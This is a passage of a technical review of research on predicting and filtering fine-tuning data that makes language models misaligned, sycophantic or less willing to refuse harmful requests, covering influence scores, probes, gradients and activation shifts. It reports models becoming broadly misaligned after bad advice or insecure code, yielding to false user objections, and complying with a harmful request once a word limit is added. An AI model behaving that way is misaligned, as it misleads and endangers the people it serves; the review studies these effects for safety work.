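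The researchers used WildGuard, a classifier that rates text for harmfulness, as a stand-in for a reader. Removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least harmful raised misalignment only to about 47%. When the researchers mixed good advice back in to make up half the data, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence), and filtering with it then changed misalignment about as much as filtering by influence. Results on half-bad data therefore need some caution, because a method can do well on such data by recognising bad text, which is easier than predicting what the text will do to a model.

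Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate each piece of advice for wrongness, potential harm, the vulnerability of the user, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be more wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were moderate, and selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting by influence. They say they have no convincing account of what makes an example influential. Some influential examples may just be better at teaching the task, since training on the least influential fifth also weakened the narrow habit of giving bad career advice, from about 95% of answers to slightly under 80%.

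These scores also came from models that were already misaligned, because Paulo and colleagues built the target from the fine-tuned model's own good and bad answers. The ranking depended heavily on the model, which limits how well scores from one model can be reused on another. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 on the car advice dataset, and some were negative on the other two datasets. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama had some effect, but generally less than filtering with OLMo's own scores.

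### Ordinary assistant behaviours

All of these results, except those on OpenAssistant, come from deliberately corrupted data. Rosser and Lee then applied their four methods to a normal training set, where they mostly failed.

They started from OLMo 3 7B as it stood after mid-training, a late phase of pretraining that concentrates on maths, code, instructions and reasoning. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples sampled from the data its developers use to turn it into an assistant. Then they picked seven behaviours that became more common:

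- bold and other structured formatting
- "on the one hand, on the other hand" framing
- references to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- politically liberal answers
- answers aligned with the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, Rosser and Lee ranked the training examples with each method, removed the top 10%, then the top 25%, and retrained. On most behaviours, no method beat random removal. For example, fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contain both "valid" and a word like "feeling" or "concern", so removing the 10% ranked highest for validating feelings should have been enough to reduce that habit, but the model validated feelings just as often. Rosser and Lee also deleted every bold marker from the training data, and the share of answers with bold text didn't fall.

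The probe's apparent success on ethical frameworks was an accident. The retrained model had barely become an assistant, and it scored like the untuned model on every other behaviour too. This shows why one should measure more than the target trait after filtering.

Refusal was the clear exception, because removing the examples that the judge or the probe ranked highest reduced it. The probe took much less compute than the judge.

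Rosser and Lee next trained the model only on coding problems. Most of the behaviours came back, including the liberal lean and the two-sided framing, which have no obvious connection to coding. Bold text and validation of feelings returned more weakly. Refusal did not rise at all until they mixed in the quarter of documents that the judge or probe had ranked highest for refusal. So refusal does depend on particular documents that one can find and remove.

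### One probe, two behaviours

The best result on real preference data also concerns refusal. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, 2026) studies a weakness that OLMo 2 7B acquires during DPO. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, with or without the added instruction "no more than 50 words". After DPO, it still refused the original request but complied in 95% of tries when the word limit was added.

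To find the cause, they collected 150 prompts on which only the later model complied. For each prompt, they subtracted the activations on the earlier model's refusal from those on the later model's harmful answer, then averaged the differences into one direction. For each pair in the training data, they subtracted the activations on the rejected answer from those on the accepted one, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the direction. This is close to projection difference, but with the rejected answer in place of the model's own. The top-ranked pairs had crude or explicit requests where the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused.

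Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs out of 378,000 and repeating DPO cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. This was a larger reduction than either an LLM judge of toxicity or a gradient-based method achieved, although both did better when the fewest pairs were removed. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the same 30,000 pairs cut the behaviour by 78% but slightly lowered maths performance. Twenty models wrote the dataset's answers, and removing all data from the worst four cut the behaviour by 84%. Identifying those four is not straightforward, because each ranking method picked a different set.

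Goodfire puts the cost of ranking the data at about $30 for the probe, $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 and sampled 100 answers to each from both models, with and without the added instruction. They then had GPT-5-mini score all 3.2 million answers. More importantly for forecasting, they needed the finished DPO model to produce the harmful answers, although the activations came from the earlier checkpoint.

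Blank, Ying and colleagues tried the same method on sycophancy in OLMo 3, with much less success (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). They measured how often a model that has answered a factual question correctly gives in when the user objects. DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32%. Using the probe to remove up to 60,000 training examples had only a weak effect.

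Only 4% of the data consists of conversations with more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in just 11 examples, and the assistant never wrongly gives way in any of them. Yet training on this data taught the model to do so. In half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every accepted answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on answers from different pairs of models, and the logarithm of the ratio between each pair's sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. When they reversed the labels on the original pairs, sycophancy was 0.6% instead of 35%.

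This forecast takes little compute. It uses only a measurement of the two models that wrote the data, so it needs no activations or fine-tuned student. It works only if we know which models wrote the pairs and someone can test those models for sycophancy.

### A bundled persona or a spread-out signal

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for why filtering works on refusal but fails on many other behaviours. The first is that the model already has one or more assistant characters from earlier training, each with its own set of behaviours, and almost any assistant-like data brings out the whole character. Removing the examples that show one behaviour would then not help, because the remaining examples would still bring out the character. The second is that fine-tuning does teach each behaviour, but through faint traces in all of the data, so no small set of examples matters much.

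Rosser and Lee lean towards the bundle account. They acknowledge that the coding experiment fits both accounts, since code written by an assistant could carry faint traces of the assistant's other habits. Better evidence comes from an experiment without training. They started the untuned model's reasoning with "Okay", a typical opening for its reasoning, and let it continue. For some behaviours, this closed the whole gap with the fine-tuned model, so the untuned model must already have had those habits. The gap remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, the same three behaviours that coding data had reproduced only weakly or not at all.

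They also repeated part of the work on an earlier version of the model, from before mid-training, which could not act as an assistant. If the model first has to learn the character, particular examples should matter more. Filtering did work modestly better on this version, most clearly for validating feelings, but they tested only two behaviours.

The bundle does not easily explain some of Rosser and Lee's own results. They conclude that fine-tuning taught the model to validate feelings, yet filtering couldn't remove the behaviour from the mid-trained model. If the behaviour wasn't already there to be elicited, and no identifiable set of examples taught it, the natural explanation is a signal spread across the data.

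The sycophancy experiments favour the spread-out signal more directly. With the same prompts and answers, the model ended up at 35% or 0.6% depending on which answers were labelled "accepted". If any assistant-like text were enough to bring out a sycophantic assistant, the labels shouldn't have mattered so much. The bundle explanation could still hold if preferring the large model's answers calls up the character of a capable assistant, and capable assistants tend to give in. This is hard to rule out, because the larger models in the study were often more sycophantic. Still, the simplest reading is that the model learned the difference between two writers, a little from each pair.

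The two explanations probably apply to different behaviours. Habits that the untuned model shows as soon as it takes on the assistant's role fit the bundle explanation, while OLMo 3's sycophancy looks more like a signal spread across the training data. Refusal fits neither explanation, because the data contain many explicit examples of both refusal and compliance.

The distinction matters for forecasting, since a spread-out signal defeats a ranking of examples without necessarily defeating a forecast for the dataset as a whole. Suppose the examples' true contributions to a trait follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Removing the top 10% lowers the average of the remaining examples by

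$$\frac{\varphi(1.28)}{0.9}\,\sigma \approx 0.195\,\sigma$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. If every example pushes in the same direction by a similar amount, say $\mu = 5\sigma$, the average falls by only 4%. The total contribution falls by 13.5%, against 10% for random removal, and a retraining experiment would struggle to detect the difference. That holds even for a perfect ranking. But the average over the whole dataset is then large and easy to estimate, so a mean projection difference could in principle still forecast the change. A bundled persona offers no such way out, because the behaviour would appear whatever the average was.

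The same reasoning applies to language-model judges. If each example looks neutral, a judge that reads them one at a time has no basis for a prediction, but a judge that reads the whole dataset might notice a pattern. *Alignment Forecasting* had its AI auditor assess the dataset as a whole. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) gives a model only the dataset and prompts it to predict how a model trained on that data will behave, even on unrelated prompts. The predictions must be specific enough to test, such as a first-person voice with archaic phrasing.

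### Auditing preference data in advance

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) came closer to a true forecast in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They predicted what DPO would change by analysing Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3, using only a model that had not yet trained on it. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, already fine-tuned on Dolci's supervised examples.

Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder instead of choosing a few trait directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to break each activation down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as religious texts or a refusal. The researchers grouped features that tend to occur together and measured how much more often each group appeared in accepted answers than in rejected ones. A group that appears more often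 in accepted answers should become more common after training.

The method predicted how DPO changed the model's answers. Comparing the predictions with changes in answers sampled before and after training gave an $R^2$ of 0.9 for groups of features across the data as a whole. The $R^2$ fell to 0.58 for predictions tied to a particular kind of prompt, such as "on speculative physics questions, the model will go along with the user more". Some of these prompt types make up only about 0.1% of the data, so a weaker result is unsurprising.

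An $R^2$ of 0.9 is very high for this field, but parts of the test were easy. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the forecast didn't have to generalize to new subjects. The same autoencoder also supplied both the prediction and the measured change, so the result shows that the data predict the features of the answers. It doesn't directly show that they predict behaviour as a judge or user would see it. Standard safety benchmarks did confirm one prediction independently. The audit had found many pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the benchmarks showed that the model became easier to misuse after DPO.

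Acting on the forecast was harder. Bhalla and colleagues treat filtering as one of several ways to stop training from rewarding an unwanted concept, and they tested it on formatting, where a simple text search can measure success. They targeted one of five habits at a time: bold text, emojis, horizontal rules, tables and em dashes. Dropping the individual tokens that a classifier flagged brought the habits close to their pre-DPO levels. But a linear probe for one habit behaved like a probe for decorated text in general, so removing what it flagged also reduced the other four. Features from the autoencoder had narrower but weaker effects. The probes' spillover suggests that a direction's overlap with its neighbours matters for filtering data as well as for forecasting.

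What the training added may explain why the formatting result differs from that of Rosser and Lee, who deleted every bold marker and saw no change. DPO had increased bold text above the earlier model's level, and filtering removed the increase. Rosser and Lee were trying to remove something the mid-trained model could already do. Data filtering can prevent a training stage from adding a behaviour, but it can't remove one that an earlier stage added.

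Two other cases in Bhalla's study fit this pattern. General sycophancy was already high before DPO, and DPO changed it only slightly. The researchers found little clearly sycophantic data outside the physics questions, so they could do little about it. They also filtered out examples of questionable fan fiction, but the model still became somewhat more willing to write it. The supervised data from the earlier stage contained a much larger group of such stories.

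### Text that moves a feature but not behaviour

All the projection scores rely on the assumption that text with the right activations will teach the corresponding behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) tested this assumption on ordinary web pages, where it failed.

The researchers fine-tuned each of four open models on harmful and on harmless versions of medical, legal and security advice. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active in the harmful versions, then steered with the most likely candidates to see which could cause misalignment on their own. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature for a harmful "jailbreak" character produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. The features existed in the original models, but finding them required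 fine-tuned models, so this method too can only partly be used before fine-tuning.

The researchers ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated each of 23 such features. The top documents were about villains, domination and coercive control, or had a mocking tone. As expected from the ranking, fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. In eight cases, it was among the 200 features whose activity rose most.

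However, the models did not become coherently misaligned, and many of their outputs just resembled web text. Vetter and colleagues cleaned up the documents for three of the features and paired each with a matching user prompt, but misalignment still peaked at 4.6%, in a run where about a third of the answers were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new prompts and answers, using each document only as inspiration. Training on these pairs raised misalignment to as much as 10.8%, in Gemma 2 9B, with only 5% of answers incoherent. In Gemma 3 27B, pairs inspired by the chosen documents led to 10.4% misalignment, compared with 4.0% for pairs inspired by random documents in the same setting, so the content of the documents also mattered.

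Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the missing element was the question-and-answer format or the phrasing of a language model. Either way, the result is a reason to be cautious about projection scores. A villain's monologue on a fan page and villainous advice from an assistant may project equally far on the same direction, so the vector filter would score them alike, but only the advice trains the model to answer users that way. Projection difference, which subtracts the projection of the model's own answer, might help, but the study didn't test it.

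### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data. It writes several answers, or rollouts, to a prompt, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Nobody can score this data before training because it doesn't exist yet. At most, one can trace a behaviour back to the rollouts that caused it, and *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) found that even this is very hard to do reliably.

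Nautiyal planted a behaviour with a known cause in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model first saw a few examples linking the nonsense word "frobnitz" to the reply "QZXBT". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, some rollouts containing the reply earned a large bonus. In a closely matched earlier version of the experiment, removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random ones had no effect, so the rewarded rollouts were a real cause that could in principle be found.

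Scores based on the gradients recorded at each training step picked out the period when the model was learning a lot, but did not identify what taught it the behaviour. About 40% of the rollouts they ranked highest were guilty, against 9% by chance. But Nautiyal added a control that ranked training steps by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour, and it matched or beat the best of the real methods in two of three training runs. Among the early steps alone, every method was close to chance.

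Scoring rollouts separately, using new ones sampled from a checkpoint saved at step 100, did no better. After correcting for the text's fluency, gradient direction separated rollouts with the behaviour from those without it at an AUROC of 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in the three runs. A new batch of rollouts from the second model lowered its AUROC from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. A researcher with only one run and one batch could therefore have reported success or failure depending on luck. Several of the filtering results on supervised data rest on about that much evidence, and adding a control for gradient size to those that use gradients would take little extra work.

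Nautiyal found one signal that held up in all three runs. The gradient of the trigger word's own tokens pointed in a consistent direction, with a cosine of 0.11 to 0.30 to the target, as long as the target came from real responses containing the word. Averaging over the whole response hid this signal. It may therefore be better to score short spans of text instead of whole examples, at least for behaviours that occur at a recognisable place in the text, which sycophancy often doesn't.

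## Measuring gradients, weight changes and activation shifts

Instead of inferring the effects of training from the data alone, researchers can measure the gradient of the first training step, then the change in the weights, and finally the shift in activations that the new weights cause. Each measurement comes later than the one before, so it leaves less to predict, but it should also be closer to the resulting behaviour. The first gradient can be computed before training, since it requires only the original model and the data.

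### The gradient of the first step

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured how the first step of fine-tuning changes the preference of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for misaligned answers. A gradient needs a quantity that varies smoothly with the weights, which a judge's verdict does not. Nadaf therefore used a margin. Each of 195 test items consists of a question $q_i$ unrelated to the training data, a misaligned answer $y_i^{\text{bad}}$ and an aligned answer $y_i^{\text{good}}$ of similar length. The margin is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities:

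$$m_i(\theta) = \log \frac{p_\theta(y_i^{\text{bad}} \mid q_i)}{p_\theta(y_i^{\text{good}} \mid q_i)}$$

Fine-tuning usually relies on Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. At the first step Adam has only one gradient to go on, so the size cancels and only the sign remains. Every weight moves by the same amount, up or down. The direction of the first step on dataset $D$, and its effect on the margin, are then

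$$u_D = -\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L_D(\theta_0)\big), \qquad R_i(D) = \langle \nabla m_i(\theta_0),\, u_D\rangle$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights. A positive $R_i$ means that a small step of training on $D$ makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one. Apart from the sign function, this is the dot product of two gradients that Kowal and colleagues reached by setting the Hessian to the identity. Its target is a preference between whole answers, though, so it makes no use of trait directions.

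The table gives the score as a cosine, which puts all the datasets on one scale.

| First step on | Cosine with the margin's gradient |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the match between prompts and answers destroyed | 0.0317 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Insecure code framed as educational | 0.0179 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

Every real dataset raises the margin, including the harmless ones, and friendly conversation raises it more than code with security holes does. Anyone who used this score to choose between datasets would therefore reject the friendly conversation first.

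The score does reflect intent when everything else is equal. The educational dataset contains the same vulnerable code as the insecure one, but the user asks for it for a security course, and Betley's group found that this framing largely prevented emergent misalignment. Insecure code scored higher than the educational version in 69% of 75 groups of related prompts, and the gap is about 7% of the level that the two datasets share. Compared with a scrambled prompt of the same length, a prompt that presents the bad behaviour as unsurprising lowered the score by slightly more than that gap, although Nadaf did not check whether it protected the fine-tuned model from misalignment. A developer can use such comparisons to judge which of two framings is safer, but not to choose between two datasets on different subjects, which is the more common problem.

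To test whether the score also predicts the effects of later training, Nadaf fine-tuned three copies of the model on each version of the code, measured the margins at six points up to step 375, and compared the changes with the first-step scores. Across groups of prompts, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.80 at every point, and it was as strong at step 20 as at step 375.

These correlations are high for this field, but they rank prompts, not datasets or traits. Scores from one version of the code predicted margin changes under the other version nearly as well. The average margin rose by similar amounts, 39.5 nats (units of natural logarithm) after insecure code and 35.0 after educational code. Most of the correlation therefore comes from prompts whose margins move easily under any training. This pattern resembles the drift that Hunter and colleagues found, with prompts in place of traits.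 To show that the score detects the effect of a particular dataset, it would have to predict margin changes better than each prompt's average change under unrelated fine-tunes does.

A shift in the margin also doesn't guarantee a change in what the model writes. A judge rated 1.8 to 5.2% of answers misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after educational code, the opposite of the expected order. In another of Nadaf's experiments, harmless data on four topics raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 115 nats, nearly as much as the 128 nats from bad data on the same number of topics. Yet the judge rated only 1% of answers misaligned after the harmless data, compared with 27% after the bad data.

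### Where the weights end up

The gradient describes the slope at the starting weights, but training soon moves the model away from them. To test how closely the first step resembles the final weight change, Nadaf took three published LoRA fine-tunes of the same model, which had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Their weight changes had cosines of only 0.0028 to 0.0037 with the margin's gradient. That is five to seven times lower than for a first step on insecure code, and the gap is larger still for a first step on ordinary chat. Some of the difference may come from the subject matter, since the first steps used code and the finished models did not. Still, the misaligned models' weight changes were the least aligned with the gradient. A weight change with a low cosine can still raise the margin, because a long path through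 billions of dimensions can reach a high margin by another route.

A more direct approach is to look for a trait in the weight changes. Nadaf first extracted a "persona subspace" from the model before fine-tuning, using a method that keeps differences in tone and length out of the contrast. The model generated one answer under a neutral prompt, then processed it twice, once after a system prompt describing the answer's author as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the author as carefully cautious. The answer is identical both times, so the difference in activations reflects the description of the author. However, the system prompts themselves still differ, and a difference in how a model processes text may not appear when it generates text.

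Twelve pairs of prompts and 24 layers gave 288 difference vectors for each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sports and code). Nadaf kept the four directions that best summarised each set. If the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ are the directions for two subjects, their overlap is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\lVert U_a^\top U_b\rVert_F^2$$

which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. The average overlap between subjects was 0.513, whereas random subspaces would overlap by 0.0008. The comparison with chance is less impressive than it looks, because directions for writing style, such as formal against casual, overlapped by 0.801. A better argument for a separate persona structure is that only 18% of the combined persona subspace lay inside the combined style subspace. Removing the persona subspace from the activations during training prevented misalignment, so it does matter for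 behaviour.

However, it barely appears in the weights. The part of each weight change that writes directly along the persona subspace made up 0.3% of the total, and a random component of equal size accounted for just as much. One explanation is that a layer can write in some other direction, which later layers turn into movement along the persona subspace. The same gap between writing and reading limited the steering forecasts of Ong and colleagues. A search for a trait direction in the weights can therefore find nothing even when the trait has changed a great deal.

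Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found a signal in the weights. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure or secure code, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, and compared each update's projection on a misalignment direction with that of a random baseline.

| Method and starting model | Insecure code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, base model | 3.15 × chance | 1.37 × chance |
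| LoRA, instruction-tuned model | 3.68 × chance | 1.71 × chance |
| Full fine-tuning, base model | 1.32 × chance | 1.28 × chance |
| Full fine-tuning, instruction-tuned model | 1.43 × chance | 1.45 × chance |

Only LoRA on insecure code stands out, and it was also the only combination that produced broad misalignment. This need not contradict Nadaf, because the directions come from different sources. Drake and Eberstadt built theirs from the answers of LoRA models that insecure code had already misaligned, which gives those models an advantage in the comparison and means the direction isn't available before fine-tuning. Even a few times chance is also a very small share of the update. In 5,120 dimensions, a random direction accounts for about 0.02% of the squared length on average, so the largest figure in the table probably corresponds to well under 1% of the update.

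Weight changes from different misaligned models have something in common. Nadaf built a second subspace of eight directions from the updates of the three published models, and found that fine-tuning concentrated in it roughly a hundredfold. The loss curves about seven times as sharply along these directions as along a random set. The low-compute influence scores ignore this curvature because they set the Hessian to the identity. But Nadaf chose the directions because misaligned models had moved along them, and did not build an equivalent set from harmless fine-tunes, so the sharp curvature may be common to fine-tuning in general. Nobody has measured how far this weight subspace overlaps with the persona subspace in the activations.

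The effects of the weight changes also do not simply add. When Nadaf summed four adapters, each trained on bad data about one subject, the merged model favoured the misaligned answers less than three of the four separate models did. A forecast that represents each dataset as a displacement and sums them would not have predicted this.

### Turning points during training

Another way to use the weights is to watch their path. In 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues reported that a small LoRA adapter turned sharply during training at about the time misalignment appeared, which suggested that the turn could serve as a warning. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same signal in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They saved the adapter's weights $w_t$ every five steps and computed

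$$c_t = \cos(w_{t+5} - w_t,\; w_{t-5} - w_t)$$

On a straight path, the previous and next positions lie on opposite sides of the current one, so $c_t$ is −1. If the adapter doubles back, $c_t$ is +1.

They trained the model in alternating phases on risky and safe financial advice, and had a judge score its answers along the way. The cosine $c_t$ spiked at about step 200 of the first phase, but the spike didn't match any change in misalignment. In later phases it oscillated without a similar spike, more strongly with each phase, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Nadaf objects that the comparison has no null, meaning a record of how these cosines behave when nothing relevant is changing. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to using the spike as a warning. Also, $c_t$ measures when an adapter changes direction, not which direction it moves towards, so its failure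 to track misalignment is weak evidence about trait directions.

Rao and colleagues initially found that about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and that further training on risky advice failed to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, training on risky advice could misalign the model again. Anyone comparing the weights or activations of such models before and after training could likewise mistake an effect of answer length for a change in alignment.

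### Shifts that misaligned models share

The third measurement, the activation shift, is the average difference between a model's activations on the same text before and after fine-tuning. Nadaf found that these shifts pointed in nearly the same direction in the three published misaligned models. Their similarity was 0.90 after a common component was removed, compared with 0.11 for adapters with matched random weights. The similarity extended to behaviour, at least as measured by the margin. Training on bad financial advice raised the margin on medical questions by 51 nats, while training on bad medical advice raised it on financial questions by 11 nats. These effects differ greatly in size, even though the similarity of two shifts is the same in either direction.

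Random adapters are a fairly weak control, because Hunter and colleagues found similar shifts even among models trained towards different traits. Three models trained on good advice about the same subjects would have been a stricter control.

Drake and Eberstadt found much less agreement. For each of four datasets, they built a misalignment direction from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. They then whitened the space, rescaling it so that activations vary equally in every direction. Without whitening, two vectors can look similar just because activations in general vary most along a few directions.

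| Pair of datasets | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|
| Code and medicine | 0.27 |
| Medicine and finance | 0.12 |
| Code and sports | 0.11 |
| Medicine and sports | 0.10 |
| Finance and sports | 0.04 |
| Code and finance | 0.03 |

The finance and sports directions had a cosine of 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after. Noise cannot explain the low figures, because directions from repeated training runs on the same code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84.

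The two results are hard to compare directly because Nadaf measured how models had shifted, while Drake and Eberstadt measured what separates bad answers from good ones. Nadaf's random adapters pass through the same uneven space but score only 0.11, so unevenness alone can't account for 0.90. The safest conclusion is that misaligned models share a component whose size depends heavily on the method of measurement. Forecasters should be wary of using a direction from one dataset to predict the effects of another, particularly when the only evidence is a raw cosine.

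*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* compares individual attention heads, the units within an attention layer that carry information between tokens. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the same three kinds of bad advice. For each head, they inserted its output from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this turned the activation at layer 23 towards a misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five by this measure in all three models.

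Next they had the fine-tuned models generate answers with the top five heads restored to their original outputs. The table compares this with restoring other heads from the same layers.

| Misaligned answers | Medicine | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads restored | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

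The heads were also partly interchangeable. Replacing the outputs of the three shared heads in one model with those from another recovered 59 to 119% of the original heads' effect on the preference for misaligned answers.

This is better evidence for a common mechanism than similarity between vectors, because changing the heads changed the behaviour. But the study is small, with one training run per dataset and nine test prompts in the final experiments. All the answers used to build the three misalignment directions came from the medical model, which may have made the directions, and therefore the chosen heads, more alike.

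### The training topic in the shift

Activation shifts can reveal what the training data was about, as well as traits. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this works even on unrelated text. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at the first five tokens. They then inserted this average into a short prompt to see which words it produced. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Adding the average difference to a model's activations also made the model write text like its training data.

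To test how informative this is, they had an AI agent work out the training objectives of 33 fine-tuned models. Given the words, some steered answers and five prompts to try on the models, the agent found the general objective for 91% of the models. An agent without the words and steered answers succeeded for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. Misalignment was harder to detect than subject matter. From the words and steered answers alone, the agent reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six misaligned models.

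The topic of the training data adds error when shifts are projected onto trait directions. A shift towards finance will usually have some projection on a sycophancy or evil direction, because unrelated directions in a model are rarely at exact right angles. That projection doesn't measure any change in the trait, and it will differ between datasets that teach the same trait through different subjects.

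Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about finance, the model can reduce its loss by representing finance all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's values. This worsened predictions on the training data in all three models they tried and improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them.

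The trace weakens quickly when the data are more varied. Adding one ordinary document for every ten training documents reduced it substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agent no longer did well on average. Training a model for general chat left little or no trace. Most of the evidence in this section comes from models trained on a single kind of bad advice, so the large, consistent shifts they show may not appear in ordinary fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee found a similar difference with data filtering, which worked on an artificial mixture but mostly failed on real assistant data.

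### LoRA rank and full fine-tuning

The same data can shift a model's activations in different directions depending on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using LoRA adapters of increasing rank, then full fine-tuning. For each resulting model, they computed the cosine between its activation shift and the misalignment direction.

| Training method | Cosine of shift with misalignment direction | Misaligned answers |
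|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.3% |

Here the geometry follows the behaviour closely. But a score that depends only on the data and the original model, such as projection difference, is identical for all four rows, so it cannot predict a change from 10.4% to 0.3%, however good the trait direction is. Predicting that change also requires knowing the training method, which no projection score described so far takes into account.

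Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little freedom to learn insecure code as a separate skill, so training relies on a misaligned persona that the model already has and that would plausibly write bad code. With more freedom, training can build the narrow skill directly. The size of the update does not seem to explain the misalignment. When they penalised full fine-tuning for moving far from the original weights, misalignment stayed at about 1% or below, while the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero.

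The pattern did not appear in the 7B and 14B versions of the model, where misalignment was low at every rank. Full fine-tuning can also cause misalignment. Training the 32B model this way on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers, and the change was spread widely across the weights. When the researchers kept only the strongest components of the weight update, misalignment rose steadily with the number they kept.

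The change of sign in the table also comes mostly from full fine-tuning rather than from the insecure code. Full fine-tuning on *secure* code also moved the instruction-tuned model away from the misalignment direction, with an average cosine of −0.065 over four runs, compared with −0.073 for insecure code. The content of the code made a clear difference only with LoRA, where secure code gave a cosine near zero.

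The largest cosine in the table, 0.17, accounts for only about 3% (0.17²) of the squared length of the shift. Drake and Eberstadt also measured the direction from the base model to its instruction-tuned version. All the fine-tunes of the instruction-tuned model had moved back along it, with cosines of −0.75 to −0.80, so this direction accounts for more than half of the squared length. The cosines were almost the same whether or not the code was secure and whichever training method they used. Models that stayed well behaved had moved back as far as those that became misaligned. The total size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is misaligned, and an error of a few percent in estimating the shared movement could obscure the much smaller part linked to misalignment.

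They also propose ranking datasets by how relevant the misalignment direction is to the training loss after full fine-tuning. This method ranked four datasets in the correct order of misalignment. A random ordering would have a 1 in 24 chance of being correct, so the result is promising but needs a larger test.

### Whether trait directions survive training

All these projections use a fixed direction, usually from the original model, to describe a model that has changed. If fine-tuning also changes the direction that represents the trait, a projection onto the old direction may no longer measure that trait.

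There is some reason to expect trait directions to stay stable during fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked these directions through the original training of OLMo-3-7B and found that they changed most near the beginning and less and less afterwards. Fine-tuning comes at the end and is usually short by comparison. Directions from the base model also still worked after each later stage of training, although preference training made evil and sycophancy harder to bring out by steering.

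Repeating the study on Apertus-8B, another open model, revealed one important exception. Directions for evil extracted before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished assistant, while early directions for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked. Stability therefore seems to depend on the trait and the model, so it is worth testing an old direction before reusing it.

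Drake and Eberstadt moved a misalignment direction between models that shared only their original training. Adding it to the second model made 2.8% of answers misaligned on average, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. The effect was small, but the direction evidently transferred in part. Steering the base model mainly made its answers incoherent, which shows that a model can contain a usable direction even if steering along it doesn't make that model coherently misaligned. The cosine between the misalignment directions of the base and instruction-tuned models was about 0.80 in the ordinary space and 0.31 after whitening, so the measured shift depends on the space used.

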